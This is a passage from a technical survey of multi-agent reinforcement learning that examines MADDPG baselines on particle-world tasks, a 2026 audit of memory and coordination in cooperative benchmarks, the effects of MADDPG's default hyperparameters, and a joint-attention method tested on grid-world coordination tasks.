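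Neither reading is consistent with Lowe and colleagues' statement that their agents learned to cover the landmarks. Most likely, their experiments used a different world size or a different measure from the code that OpenAI later released. The figures still show how MADDPG ranks against DDPG, but not how well either solved the task.

### Simple rules and optimal assignments

Comparison with a hand-written rule shows how much of a score requires coordination. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling the Dynamic Joint Policy of Teammates with Attention Multi-agent DDPG*, tested a rule that sends every agent to its nearest landmark. For the chase, the corresponding rule is to head for the prey's current position. Their method, ATT-MADDPG, gives the centralised critic several value estimates, each meant to represent a group of similar teammate actions, and learns how to weight them. The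 scores are averages over 50 runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Spread | Predator-prey |
|---|---|---|
| ATT-MADDPG, four estimates | −1.268 | 3.589 |
| MADDPG with partly shared critics | −1.586 | 2.473 |
| MADDPG | −1.767 | 1.920 |
| Nearest-target rule | −2.105 | 1.903 |
| ATT-MADDPG without the weighting | −2.825 | 1.899 |

MADDPG beat the rule on Spread and nearly tied with it in the chase. The rule fails on Spread when agents share a nearest landmark. For a given set of landmarks, let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the fractions of the square closest to each one. Three agents placed at random have three different nearest landmarks with probability $6p_1p_2p_3$, which is at most 6/27. The rule therefore covers all the landmarks in at most about 22% of episodes, so a team that regularly covers them all must have learned to divide them up.

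Mao and colleagues changed the task, however. Their plane is 10 by 10, agents set their velocity directly and observe their teammates' velocities, and the reward has no collision penalty. MADDPG's score of −1.767 also matches the average distance in the 2017 table exactly, apart from the sign. This may be a coincidence, but that would be surprising because the two worlds have different dimensions. If the number came from the 2017 paper, comparing it with the rule's score is meaningless.

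A planner could instead assign each agent to a landmark to minimize the total distance. Suppose two agents stand on a line at −0.2 and 0.3, with landmarks at 0.1 and 0.8. The landmark at 0.1 is the closest one to both agents, so the nearest-landmark rule sends them both there. The best assignment sends the first agent to 0.1 and the second to 0.8, for a total distance of 0.8, compared with 1.2 for the reverse assignment. With three agents there are only six assignments to check, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one quickly for much larger teams.

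*Learning Graph-Enhanced Commander-Executor for Multi-Agent Navigation* (2023) uses this algorithm as an expert, and rewards a learned assignment module according to how its distance cost compares with the algorithm's. The paper describes the algorithm as only approximately optimal, but it is exact for this problem. The comparison tests one part of a navigation system, not MADDPG. Published scores of MADDPG on Spread against an optimal assignment are hard to find, though such a score would be easy to compute and would show how much room for improvement remains. Minimising total distance does not quite maximise the return, because agents may collide on the way, but it should come close.

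### What agents in Spread cannot see

Agents in Spread do not observe their teammates' velocities, although the Farama Foundation calls the default setting of MPE2 "full observability" and Lyu and colleagues consider the particle tasks almost fully observable. By "full", the Farama Foundation means that the observation includes every agent and landmark. Both OpenAI's code and the Farama Foundation's PettingZoo version leave out teammates' velocities, and *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) lists the same 18 numbers for each agent's observation.

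The missing velocities can matter because an agent at top speed drifts another 0.6 after it stops pushing. Two teammates seen at the same point but moving at top speed in opposite directions may therefore come to rest 1.2 apart. A policy that acts only on the latest observation must respond to both in the same way.

One step of memory is enough to recover the missing information. In OpenAI's version, each position changes by 0.1 times the new velocity, so agent $i$ can work out the velocity of teammate $j$ exactly:

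$$v_j^t = v_i^t + \frac{(p_j - p_i)^t - (p_j - p_i)^{t-1}}{0.1}$$

Suppose a teammate was 0.50 to the right of agent $i$ one step ago and is now 0.45 to the right, while agent $i$ is moving right at 0.2. The gap has closed by 0.05 in a step of length 0.1, a rate of 0.5, so the teammate is moving left at 0.3. Later versions of PettingZoo update positions before velocities, so the same calculation gives the teammate's velocity one step earlier.

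In *CESMA*, Lin, Debord and colleagues (2019) also class Spread as partially observable because of the velocities. They first train one central controller that sees everything, then train separate agents to imitate it. If the controller acts differently in two situations that look identical to an agent, that agent cannot imitate it in both. Lin and colleagues prove that this limits how closely the agents can match the controller, though the loss was negligible in some of their experiments. Spread hides a little of the state from each agent, and whether that affects performance has to be tested by experiment.

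### The 2026 audit

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments on 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks. They tested whether good scores require agents to use history to infer what is hidden and to coordinate using local information, which is what the Dec-POMDP model is supposed to be about.

They trained independent PPO and MAPPO with both reactive policies, which act only on the latest observation, and recurrent policies, which carry a memory. They ran each combination with 10 seeds and no parameter sharing, and computed six measures on the trained policies. Five of the measures use mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, which is how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. When variables appear after a bar, the measure includes only what $X$ adds to the information in those variables. In the table, $O$ is an agent's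 current observation, $A$ its current action, $H$ its memory and $\tau$ its record of observations and actions up to the previous step. The letters $i$ and $j$ denote two agents.

| Measure | Definition | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Memory gain | Return with memory minus return without | Whether memory improves performance |
| Observation-action relevance | $I(O^i; A^i)$ | Actions that depend on the current observation |
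| History-action relevance | $I(H^i; A^i \mid O^i)$ | Actions that depend on the past as well |
| Private information flow | $I(\tau^i, O^i; A^j \mid \tau^j, O^j)$ | One agent's information predicting another's action |
| Action coupling | $I(A^i; A^j \mid O^i, O^j)$ | Actions that go together at the same moment |
| Directed action information | $I(\tau^i; A^j \mid \tau^j)$, averaged over the episode | One agent's past predicting another's next action |

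Estimates of mutual information are often above zero even for unrelated quantities. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffled each agent's actions within episodes, recomputed the measures, and counted a value only if it exceeded the average for the shuffled data. For the memory criterion, they also required a statistically significant gain in return. The next table gives the number of scenarios that met each of the four criteria.

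| Suite | Memory helps | Teammate's information predicts actions | Simultaneous coordination | Coordination over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle tasks | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX V1, simplified StarCraft battles | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX V2, randomised battles | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax, robots with one agent per body part | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
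| Hanabi, a card game | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1, a cooking game | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2, with hidden information | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

The particle tasks were the only suite in which every scenario met every criterion. This is surprisingly good for such small, old tasks, and it counts against dismissing them as trivial. However, the suite had only three scenarios, and all of them passing is more likely than all passing in a suite of nine or eleven.

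The criteria are also lenient. A measure with no real signal would exceed the average of its shuffled values about half the time. Tessera and colleagues then took the highest value across agents and the four training combinations, so one combination was enough to pass. They chose this rule to avoid wrongly declaring a property absent, which makes their negative findings stronger than their positive ones. Even so, many scenarios in the other suites failed.

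### How to read the memory gains

The median gain from memory was 14.84 on Speaker-Listener, 6.50 on Reference and 2.50 on Spread, all statistically significant. The velocities missing from the observations are a natural explanation for the gain on Spread, which is modest at 0.1 per step over 25 steps. With PettingZoo's default weights and no change in contacts, a gain of 0.1 in one agent's reward means the nearest agent to each landmark is about 0.07 closer. If the return sums three agents' rewards, that distance is about 0.02. Spread can therefore be nearly fully observable, as Lyu and colleagues judged, even though memory helps a little.

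The much larger gain on Speaker-Listener is harder to explain, because the task doesn't require memory. The speaker sees the target's colour at every step and can keep sending the same symbol. The listener sees the positions of the landmarks and, from the second step on, receives that symbol. A reactive pair can therefore solve the task almost perfectly, and the MADDPG agents that reached the target in 84.0% of episodes were reactive. The same reasoning applies to Reference, in which each agent always sees its partner's target.

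The gain on Speaker-Listener is also too large to come from remembering the message. A listener that hears nothing and waits in the middle of the landmarks loses about 11 per episode in squared distance. If the return includes that distance once, a gain of 14.84 means that the reactive agents did worse than this listener. If it includes the distance twice, once for each agent, the gain is still about two thirds of the most that communication could add. The recurrent agents probably learned the code more reliably than the reactive ones.

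Tessera and colleagues' other measures support this interpretation. History-action relevance was highest on Spread, where memory improved the return least. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was only about 0.10 on Speaker-Listener and 0.06 on Reference. If the gains came from using the past, we would expect the opposite order.

Differences in training may also account for part of the gains. According to the paper's appendix, reactive MAPPO ran 128 copies of the particle environment in parallel, while recurrent MAPPO and both versions of independent PPO ran 16. All of them trained for 10 million steps and collected 128 steps per copy between updates, so reactive MAPPO had about 610 rounds of updates and recurrent MAPPO about 4,880. Independent PPO did not have this imbalance, so reporting the gain from memory separately for each algorithm would help show how much the imbalance mattered.

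The audit's coordination measures fit the design of the tasks better. Directed action information was highest on Speaker-Listener, at more than 0.15, as expected when one agent instructs another. Private information flow was highest on Spread. Tessera and colleagues take this to mean that agents use their teammates' private trajectories to avoid choosing the same landmark. They warn, however, that these measures capture statistical dependence and not causes. The Spread result could also be partly an artefact. All the agents see the same landmarks, so if the estimate of what an agent knows from its own history is incomplete, a teammate's history will fill the gaps and seem informative.

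In a separate test, Tessera and colleagues intervened on the inputs of reactive agents trained with independent PPO, adding random noise to their observations, up to half of each input's normal standard deviation. Returns fell more on Spread than on Reference, which fits the higher observation-action relevance on Spread. The test shows that the agents use their observations to navigate, but it doesn't show how they divide the landmarks, because even agents with fixed roles, such as always taking the first landmark, would need to see where that landmark is.

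All these results come from policies trained with independent PPO and MAPPO. Tessera and colleagues point out that another algorithm could produce different values on the same task, so a MADDPG team might coordinate less, or differently. The audit does allow one test of MADDPG's main idea, the centralised critic, because MAPPO has one and independent PPO does not. MAPPO's median advantage over independent PPO was 2.02 on Reference, 1.60 on Speaker-Listener and 0.96 on Spread, in each case smaller than the gain from memory. The large gap between MADDPG and DDPG on Speaker-Listener therefore doesn't show how much a centralised critic adds to other algorithms.

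### What the tasks leave untested

Episodes are short, at 25 steps. In Spread and Speaker-Listener, an agent typically reaches its destination in about eight steps and then only has to stay there. None of these tasks requires a plan with several stages, in which an early mistake shows up a hundred steps later.

The rewards are dense. In Spread, an agent that moves towards an uncovered landmark usually improves the team's reward at once, even if its teammates are doing nothing useful. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) uses a harder version in which the agents get a positive reward only when they have covered all the landmarks. If covering means being within 0.1 of a landmark, three agents placed at random succeed about three times in a million. Agents have to find this reward before they can learn from it, so the paper's method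 trains them through a sequence of easier tasks. Success on ordinary Spread is little evidence that a method can find such rare rewards.

The cooperative tasks use small teams, with two or three agents by default. Adding agents to Spread gives the critic more inputs, which makes the task harder, but it also shortens the distance each agent has to travel, because the square stays the same size and the landmarks are closer together. With agents at random points, the average distance from a landmark to its nearest agent falls from 0.64 with three agents and three landmarks to 0.45 with six of each.

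Finally, the usual evaluation pairs agents with the teammates they trained with. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can be misleading, using a game in which four agents choose actions and predict each other's choices. Recurrent agents scored 9.97 together. Agents that received no observations scored about 9, because they had learned fixed habits that their teammates could rely on. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with ones following fixed policies, the recurrent agents' score dropped to 4.80. Agents trained with fixed-policy partners from the start learned to predict them, provided they had memory.

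That game is not a particle task, but Speaker-Listener has the same weakness, because it favours none of the six possible codes. If each run settled on a code at random, a speaker from one successful run and a listener from another would agree on an average of one symbol in three. A listener that always reached the target with its own speaker would then reach it only a third of the time with the new one, which is no better than if it ignored the messages.

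## The default settings and what they do

MADDPG's "defaults" can mean either of two slightly different sets of numbers. Lowe and colleagues give one set in the appendix to the 2017 paper. The other comes from the released code, where OpenAI's README lists the options a user can change and the trainer fixes the rest. The table takes the fixed values from the copy of the trainer in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Effective Coverage Control with Connectivity Constraints*.

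| Setting | 2017 paper | Released code | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser and learning rate | Adam, 0.01 | Adam, 0.01 | Yes |
| Discount $\gamma$ | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Target rate $\tau$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Buffer capacity | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 transitions | Yes |
| Time between updates | 100 samples | 100 steps | Yes |
| Batch | 1,024 episodes | 1,024 transitions | No |
| Hidden layers | Two of 64 units, but 128 for Spread and predator-prey | Two of 64 units | In part |
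| Training length | 25,000 episodes for Speaker-Listener, otherwise until convergence | 60,000 episodes | No |
| Episode length | Not stated | 25 steps | Paper silent |
| Data needed before the first update | Not stated | 25,600 transitions | Paper silent |
| Gradient clipping | Not stated | Norm of 0.5 for each weight matrix or bias vector | Paper silent |
| Penalty on the actor's logits | Not stated | 0.001 times their mean square | Paper silent |

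The difference in width affects Spread, the task on which later papers most often run MADDPG. The code's default networks are half as wide as those used for the 2017 Spread results. Widening both actors and critics from 64 to 128 units increases the parameter count for a team of three from 43,218 to 135,570.

Defaults also change as people copy the code. The training script in the coverage-control project is based on OpenAI's, but it defaults to a learning rate of 0.012, episodes of 120 steps, 15,000 episodes, and tanh units instead of the paper's ReLU. "The defaults of the open-source code" is therefore ambiguous without the name of the repository.

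### Episodes or transitions

The trainer fills each batch by picking 1,024 random positions in the buffer, each holding a single transition, and the algorithm listing in the paper also samples single transitions. The paper mistakenly gives the batch size as 1,024 episodes, which would contain 25,600 transitions. The copied script's help text for the batch-size option also gives the unit as episodes, so the mistake is probably not confined to the paper.

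Later papers have also given the batch size in episodes rather than transitions. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* gives 1,024 episodes. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) lists 1,256 episodes of up to 50 steps, with a buffer of 100,000 data points. Each update would then use up to 62,800 transitions, nearly two thirds of the buffer, so the true figure is almost certainly 1,256 transitions. CleanMARL does draw whole episodes, 10 at a time by default, so setting its batch size to 1,024 on a 25-step task would make batches 25 times as large as OpenAI's.

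Whether batch size is counted in episodes or transitions also matters for the 2017 comparison with on-policy methods, which discard their data after each update. With 1,024 episodes per update, REINFORCE would have had only 24 updates in 25,000 episodes, and its poor result on Speaker-Listener would mean very little. Lowe and colleagues mention that TRPO did better with a batch size of 50, which gave it more updates than MADDPG. Fifty transitions per update would give 12,500 updates, about twice MADDPG's number, while 50 episodes would give only 500. Their remark therefore fits a batch size counted in transitions, at least for TRPO.

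### When training starts

The buffer's capacity is only a maximum. The trainer also has a minimum, the number of transitions the buffer must hold before the first update:

$$\text{minimum} = \text{batch size} \times \text{maximum episode length} = 1{,}024 \times 25 = 25{,}600$$

This is exactly 1,024 episodes, which may be where the paper's phrase came from. The variable that holds the number is misleadingly named `max_replay_buffer_len`, because the code uses it only as a minimum. That name may also explain why *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning* (2021) describes the default buffer as the last 1,024 episodes.

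On the particle tasks, the wait before training starts is short, about 4% of a run of 25,000 episodes. But the minimum number of stored transitions grows with the maximum episode length, and a user who changes only that option may not notice. At 500 steps per episode, the agents collect 512,000 transitions with untrained networks. From 977 steps upwards, the minimum exceeds the buffer's capacity, so the update function does nothing for the whole run and the "trained" agents still have their initial random networks. Episodes that end early do not lower the minimum, because it depends on the maximum length that the user sets.

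With OpenAI's trainer at its default settings, a run of 20,000 steps would end before the first update. PettingZoo's *AgileRL* tutorial script also trains for only 20,000 steps, as a demonstration, but it begins learning after 500.

### The learning budget

Once training has started, every agent updates its critic and actor once every 100 environment steps. The 25,000 episodes in the 2017 paper come to 625,000 steps if each episode has 25 steps, so each agent makes at most 6,250 updates. The wait before training starts reduces that number.

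| | 25,000 episodes | 60,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 625,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Updates | 5,995 | 14,745 |
| Transitions drawn from the buffer | 6.1 million | 15.1 million |
| Average uses of each transition | 9.8 | 10.1 |

Deep learning usually involves far more than 6,000 updates. The agents reuse their data a fair amount, about ten times per transition, but each large batch updates the networks only once.

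The average of ten also hides a large imbalance. In the shorter run the buffer never fills, so the trainer draws evenly from everything the agents have done so far, and old transitions have had more chances. A transition stored at step $s$, after the wait, has an expected number of uses of about

$$\frac{1{,}024}{100}\,\ln\frac{625{,}000}{s}$$

Training uses each transition collected before the first update, when the agents are untrained, about 33 times. It uses a transition from the middle of the run 7 times, and one from the last tenth, when the agents are at their best, 0.5 times on average. This imbalance worsens the problem of teammates' stale actions in the actor's update.

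Jensen and Goppelsroeder cut the buffer to 100,000 transitions, or 4,000 episodes of 25 steps, to avoid keeping data that are too old. They left the learning rate, target rate and update interval at the 2017 values. The average number of times a transition is used hardly changes, because a transition that stays for 1,000 updates has about a 1% chance of being in each batch. But transitions from different parts of the run are now used almost equally often, except those at either end.

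### Discount and target rate

The default discount suits tasks where the consequences of an action show up soon. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the weights on all future rewards add up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 20$, so the effective horizon is about 20 steps. A typical trip in Spread takes about eight steps, and a reward that far away still has a weight of 0.66. At 100 steps the weight is only 0.006. If a team gets a reward of 10 for finishing a job that takes that long, the critic should value the first move towards it at 0.06, a difference that the critic's own error can easily hide.

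At $\gamma = 0.99$ the same reward would have a weight of 0.37, so raising the discount looks like the obvious change for a longer task. On its own it can backfire, because the discount also affects how long the critic takes to learn. Suppose the reward is a constant $r$ and the critic fits its targets perfectly, so that its estimate is $V = r + \gamma V'$, where $V'$ is the target network's estimate. Each update then moves the target network's estimate by

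$$\tau\,(V - V') = \tau\,\big(r - (1-\gamma)V'\big)$$

Each update shrinks the gap between $V'$ and the correct value $r/(1-\gamma)$ by a fraction $\tau(1-\gamma)$. At the default settings this fraction is 0.0005, so about 5% of the gap is left when the run ends after 5,995 updates. If $\gamma$ were 0.99 and everything else stayed the same, the fraction would be 0.0001 and 55% of the gap would be left.

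An error that is the same for every action doesn't affect the actor, because the actor uses only the critic's slope. But the delay also applies to differences between actions. A reward's effect on the value estimates moves back through the target network one step at a time, and each step takes about $1/\tau = 100$ updates. A reward 20 steps away needs about 2,000 updates to affect the value of the first action, and one 100 steps away needs about 10,000, which is more than the whole 25,000-episode run provides. These estimates are rough, since a network can generalise from states near the reward to states further away, but they suggest that a longer task needs a higher discount factor together with either more updates or a larger $\tau$.

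### Learning rate

Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so the step is about as large as the learning rate whether the gradient is large or small. With a learning rate of 0.01, each weight can move by about 0.01 per update.

How much that matters depends on the number of inputs. For a unit in a network's first layer with $n$ inputs of size 1, Adam's first update moves every weight by 0.01 in the direction that reduces the loss. These effects add up, so the sum going into the unit changes by $0.01n$. That is about 0.7 for the 69 inputs of a Spread critic, which is large but tolerable, and 100 for a layer that takes in 10,000 numbers from an image. A change of 100 can push a ReLU unit so far below zero that it outputs zero for every input and stops learning. Later updates partly cancel one another, so this calculation overstates the long-run effect,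 but a learning rate that works on short vectors may still be much too high for images.

Recurrent networks apply the same weights at every time step, so one change to the weights takes effect 25 times in a 25-step episode, and those effects can compound.

The high learning rate also makes up for the small number of updates. At a rate of 0.01, a weight can change by at most about 60 over 5,995 updates. At 0.0001, the limit is about 0.6, which may be too little for a critic whose estimates start near zero and must reach returns of −100 or below. If the trainer updated after every step, the limit at 0.0001 would again be about 60. Lowering the learning rate without updating more often can therefore make MADDPG look worse because training stops too early.

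### Cheap data and large rewards

Updating once every 100 steps makes sense when the simulator is fast. The particle world needs only a few additions and multiplications per step, so collecting 100 transitions takes less computation than one update. On a slow simulator or a real robot, collecting them takes longer than an update. A budget of 100,000 steps would allow only 745 updates at the default settings. Updating every 10 steps would allow ten times as many, but each transition would be used about 76 times on average instead of about 8, which increases the risk that the critic overfits a small data set.

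The effects of gradient clipping and the penalty on logits both depend on the size of the rewards. With three untrained agents in the original Spread, the shared reward is roughly −9 per step. A new critic's estimates are near zero, so the derivative of its loss with respect to the output bias is about 18, and clipping cuts it to 0.5. Adam then rescales the gradient, so the step is about the same size as it would be without clipping. But clipping does remove most of the difference between batches with large and small errors, which limits the damage from an unusual batch.

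The logit penalty, by contrast, matters more when rewards are small. Its slope with respect to one of five logits $\ell$ is $0.0004\,\ell$, or 0.0008 for a logit of 2. This is negligible in Spread, where the critic's values run to tens or hundreds. In a task with rare rewards of 0 or 1, the critic is almost flat over most of the space, so the penalty may be the largest term in the actor's loss there, pulling the actor back towards choosing all moves equally often. That helps exploration early on but discourages agents from committing to a choice when the reward for doing so is small. The defaults do not rescale rewards, so dividing every reward by 100, which leaves the task unchanged, makes the penalty 100 times as strong relative to the reward.

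### Evidence on sensitivity

The best support for a learning rate of 0.01 comes from tasks close to the original ones. In *A New Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen (2019) compared MADDPG with CTEDD, a method that first trains policies that see the full state and then trains local policies to imitate them. The four tasks were particle-world games for three agents that could send each other short messages, including two variants of Spread. Chen tried learning rates of 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002 for CTEDD and noticed no significant effect on performance, though 0.005 seemed slightly more reliable. Chen reports that similar tests on MADDPG confirmed that 0.01 was a good choice, but the paper gives no scores for them, so they count as a sanity check rather than a sweep. Ackermann and colleagues also settled on 0.01 in the search they ran for MATD3.

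Chen's results cast more doubt on the default training length. On the first variant of Spread, CTEDD agents with three-number messages reached an average test score of −390 after about 150,000 episodes. The corresponding MADDPG agents needed about 300,000, five times the released code's default. Ordinary Spread may need fewer episodes, because messages make the policies harder to learn, but a MADDPG run that stops at the default 60,000 may not have levelled off.

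*Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* gives evidence that the best settings can differ even within the particle world. The paper started from the 2017 values, varied one setting at a time, and used a learning rate of 0.001 in all its experiments. On a version of Speaker-Listener with six landmarks, a discount of 0.75 worked best after 50,000 episodes. An agent with that discount looks only about four steps ahead, half the length of a typical trip. This can work because the reward improves with every step towards the target, so the listener doesn't need to foresee its arrival. A low discount also lets the critic settle faster, because by the formula above the gap to the correct value shrinks five times as fast at 0.75 as at 0.95. That may matter more than foresight when there are few updates. The paper's MADDPG also differed from OpenAI's in other ways, including one-hot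 actions and fresh actions from teammates in the actor's update, so the values may not carry over to the released code.

Chu and Ye (2017) came closest to sweeping MADDPG's learning rate outside the particle world, in *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. They compared MADDPG with three variants that share parameters between agents, using Waterworld, a task in which agents must collect food together and avoid poison. Two agents each observed at least 212 numbers, mostly from noisy range sensors, and episodes lasted up to 500 steps.

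| Actor's rate | Critic's rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | MADDPG learned about as well as the variant with one shared actor and critic |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | MADDPG and that variant degraded drastically; the other two stayed above a return of 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | Every method did worse, and MADDPG's return fell greatly |

A rate of 0.001, a tenth of the published default, was still too high for MADDPG on this task. The number of inputs cannot fully explain this. Two agents with 212 observations and 2 actions each give the critic 428 inputs, and by the first-update calculation a rate of 0.001 changes a unit's sum by about 0.4, less than the default does in Spread. The long episodes, the sensor noise and the different rewards may all have contributed. Chu and Ye write that they kept all hyperparameters the same as in the original MADDPG, which is hard to reconcile with a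 starting rate of 0.0001. OpenAI created its MADDPG repository only in February 2018, so Chu and Ye presumably used their own implementation. The test covers one task and three combinations of rates, so it shows that MADDPG can be sensitive to the learning rate, but not which rate is best in general.

Later researchers who chose their own learning rates have mostly used lower ones. *Representation Learning For Efficient Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a random search for MADDPG over six rates from 0.001 down to 0.000001. The search did not include the published default of 0.01, so it does not show whether that rate would have done better. It also covered TD3-style noise settings, and each task used the largest batch that fit on the GPU. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* kept 0.01 in the particle world but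 raised the discount to 0.97 for its 50-step episodes.

It is hard to find a published grid that varies MADDPG's learning rate, discount and update interval together and gives the score for every combination. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* includes a grid search for MADDPG, but its appendix lists only the values tried and the values chosen. Such lists show which setting did best but not how much worse the others scored, which a reader needs to know to judge a baseline that nobody tuned.

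A lower learning rate does not guarantee stable training either. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Multiagent Rendezvous* (2020) used MADDPG as a baseline for agents that have to meet in a space with obstacles. It kept the default networks and batch size but lowered the learning rate to 0.0005. Training took about a million steps to converge, and 3 of the 10 seeds failed to converge. The baseline was the best of the ten policies, which favors MADDPG. If three runs in ten fail, an experiment with three seeds has about a two-in-three chance of at least one failure, and its average may depend more on how many runs failed than on how well a successful MADDPG team performs.

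## The meetup task: one comparison examined

Dennis Lee, Chase Kew and Aleksandra Faust, who worked on that rendezvous study, later worked with Natasha Jaques and other colleagues on a Google paper that used MADDPG as a baseline, *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning* (2021). It proposed that agents coordinate better if they get a small reward for attending to the same things as their teammates. One of its test tasks was Meetup, in which three agents must gather at a single landmark without being told which one. The new method outperformed MADDPG, but the team had tuned its own method and run MADDPG with default settings.

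### The reward in Meetup

Meetup runs in a multi-agent version of Minigrid, a library of small grid worlds. Each agent observes the whole grid, including the type and colour of every object, as well as its own position and the direction it faces. Training uses three landmarks. At each step the target is whichever landmark is "closest to all three agents", and each agent's reward is the change in its own distance from that target. A decrease in distance must count as positive, since the agents would otherwise learn to move away. When all three agents stand next to the same landmark, they get a bonus of 1 and the episode ends.

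The target can switch during an episode. For example, suppose that "closest" means the smallest total distance, and that a corridor has landmark A at cell 0, landmark B at cell 10 and the third landmark far away. Agents 1, 2 and 3 are at cells 3, 5 and 6. Their distances from A add up to 14 and those from B to 16, so A is the target. If agents 2 and 3 each step right while agent 1 stays put, the totals become 16 and 14, and B becomes the target.

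The written definition leaves open which distances to compare when this happens. Three readings are possible, and they give very different rewards:

| | Progress towards old target A | Progress towards new target B | Old distance from A minus new distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, stays at 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 − 7 = −4 |
| Agent 2, moves from 5 to 6 | −1 | 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Agent 3, moves from 6 to 7 | −1 | 1 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
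| Team | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Under the first reading, the team loses reward when its target changes. Under the second, agents can gain reward without ever meeting. If agents 2 and 3 step back, the target returns to A and they each earn another 1, so moving back and forth could eventually earn more than the bonus. The third reading rules this out because, apart from discounting, an agent's distance rewards over an episode add up to its starting distance from the first target minus its final distance from the last one. But under this reading agent 1 loses four points for standing still while its teammates moved. A critic that receives every agent's actions should be most useful here, since an agent's own action explains so little of its reward.

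### A task missing from the 2017 paper

Lee and colleagues describe Meetup as a discrete version of a particle-world task from the MADDPG paper, but none of the six tasks that Lowe and colleagues describe there has that name or requires agents to agree on a landmark. The same is true of the additional tasks in OpenAI's released particle-world code. The closest task is Spread, where agents must instead separate and cover all the landmarks, so a team that does this perfectly would not earn Meetup's bonus.

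This is only a guess, but the mistaken credit may have come through *R-MADDPG for Partially Observable Environments and Limited Communication* (2020), whose first author, Rose Wang, also led the rendezvous study. Its "simultaneous arrival" task requires agents to reach a goal at the same moment, and Wang and colleagues present it as an extension of the 2017 work. There is also a particle-world task very like Meetup, in which two agents can meet at any of four evenly spaced points. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, use it to compare how often agents from different training methods sabotage the task when paired with agents they should not work well with. They credit the task to a 2023 paper by Charakorn and colleagues, which is too late to be the source.

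Meetup's origin affects how far one should trust the default settings. Lowe and colleagues chose the published settings for other tasks, which use short lists of numbers as input instead of a grid. The settings are therefore less likely to suit Meetup than if it had been one of MADDPG's own tasks.

### Rewarding shared attention

The method of Lee and colleagues needs a measure of what each agent is attending to, and they get it from the agent's network.

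1. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across the whole grid, computes features for every cell. The network adds a code for the cell's location.
2. From these it computes a key and a value for each cell.
3. A long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network that carries information from step to step, produces four queries. Each query goes to one attention head.
4. Each head multiplies its query with all the keys and turns the results into weights that add up to 1 over the grid.
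5. The weighted sum of the values goes back into the LSTM, which then determines the action.

Averaging the four heads gives agent $k$'s attention map $A^k$. The extra reward compares the maps of all pairs of agents:

$$r^{JA} = -\sum_{j}\sum_{k} \mathrm{JSD}(A^j, A^k)$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical maps and at most 0.69 for maps with no overlap. Each agent maximises its task reward plus $\beta\, r^{JA}$. Early attention is mostly noise, so the weight $\beta$ starts at 0 and rises to 0.01 over the first 200,000 steps.

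Suppose two agents each put 90% of their attention on landmark A and 10% on B, and the third does the reverse. The divergence is 0.37 for each of the two mismatched pairs, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so $r^{JA}$ is about −1.47. Multiplying by 0.01 gives each agent a penalty of about 0.015 per step. A step towards the target earns 1 if distance is measured in cells. The incentive is therefore small, and I expect it to matter mainly when the task reward does not yet favour any landmark, or when the agents have not yet discovered a reward that requires cooperation.

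The agents learn with PPO, and their critics use only local information. However, the agents still need to compare attention maps during training, so the method also uses centralised training with decentralised execution, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

### Results on three tasks

The study has two other coordination tasks. In ColorGather, the grid contains coins of three colours. All agents get a reward for the first coin anyone collects, and after that for each coin of whichever colour the team has collected most. In StagHunt, a berry is worth 1 point to the agent that picks it up, while a stag is worth 5 points to both agents, but one must stand beside it while the other catches it.

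Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of agent: MADDPG, independent PPO with an LSTM, the attention network trained without the extra reward, and the full joint-attention method. They trained five sets of agents per method and evaluated each set for 10 episodes after every 3,000 episodes of training.

On all three tasks, independent PPO learned slowly and ended with poor performance. MADDPG learned faster and more steadily but settled on a suboptimal policy. The attention network overtook both even without the extra reward. Adding that reward improved results significantly further on Meetup and StagHunt, but not on ColorGather. Lee and colleagues attribute the ColorGather result to the lack of a penalty for taking the wrong coin, which lets agents do well by collecting whatever is nearest. Both kinds of attention agent did so about a quarter of the time.

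The largest qualitative difference was in StagHunt, where only the joint-attention agents learned to catch stags and all the others collected berries. On Meetup, the attention maps of the joint-attention agents converged on one landmark and on each other, while agents without the extra reward spread their attention over several landmarks. These maps are selected samples, but they are consistent with the scores.

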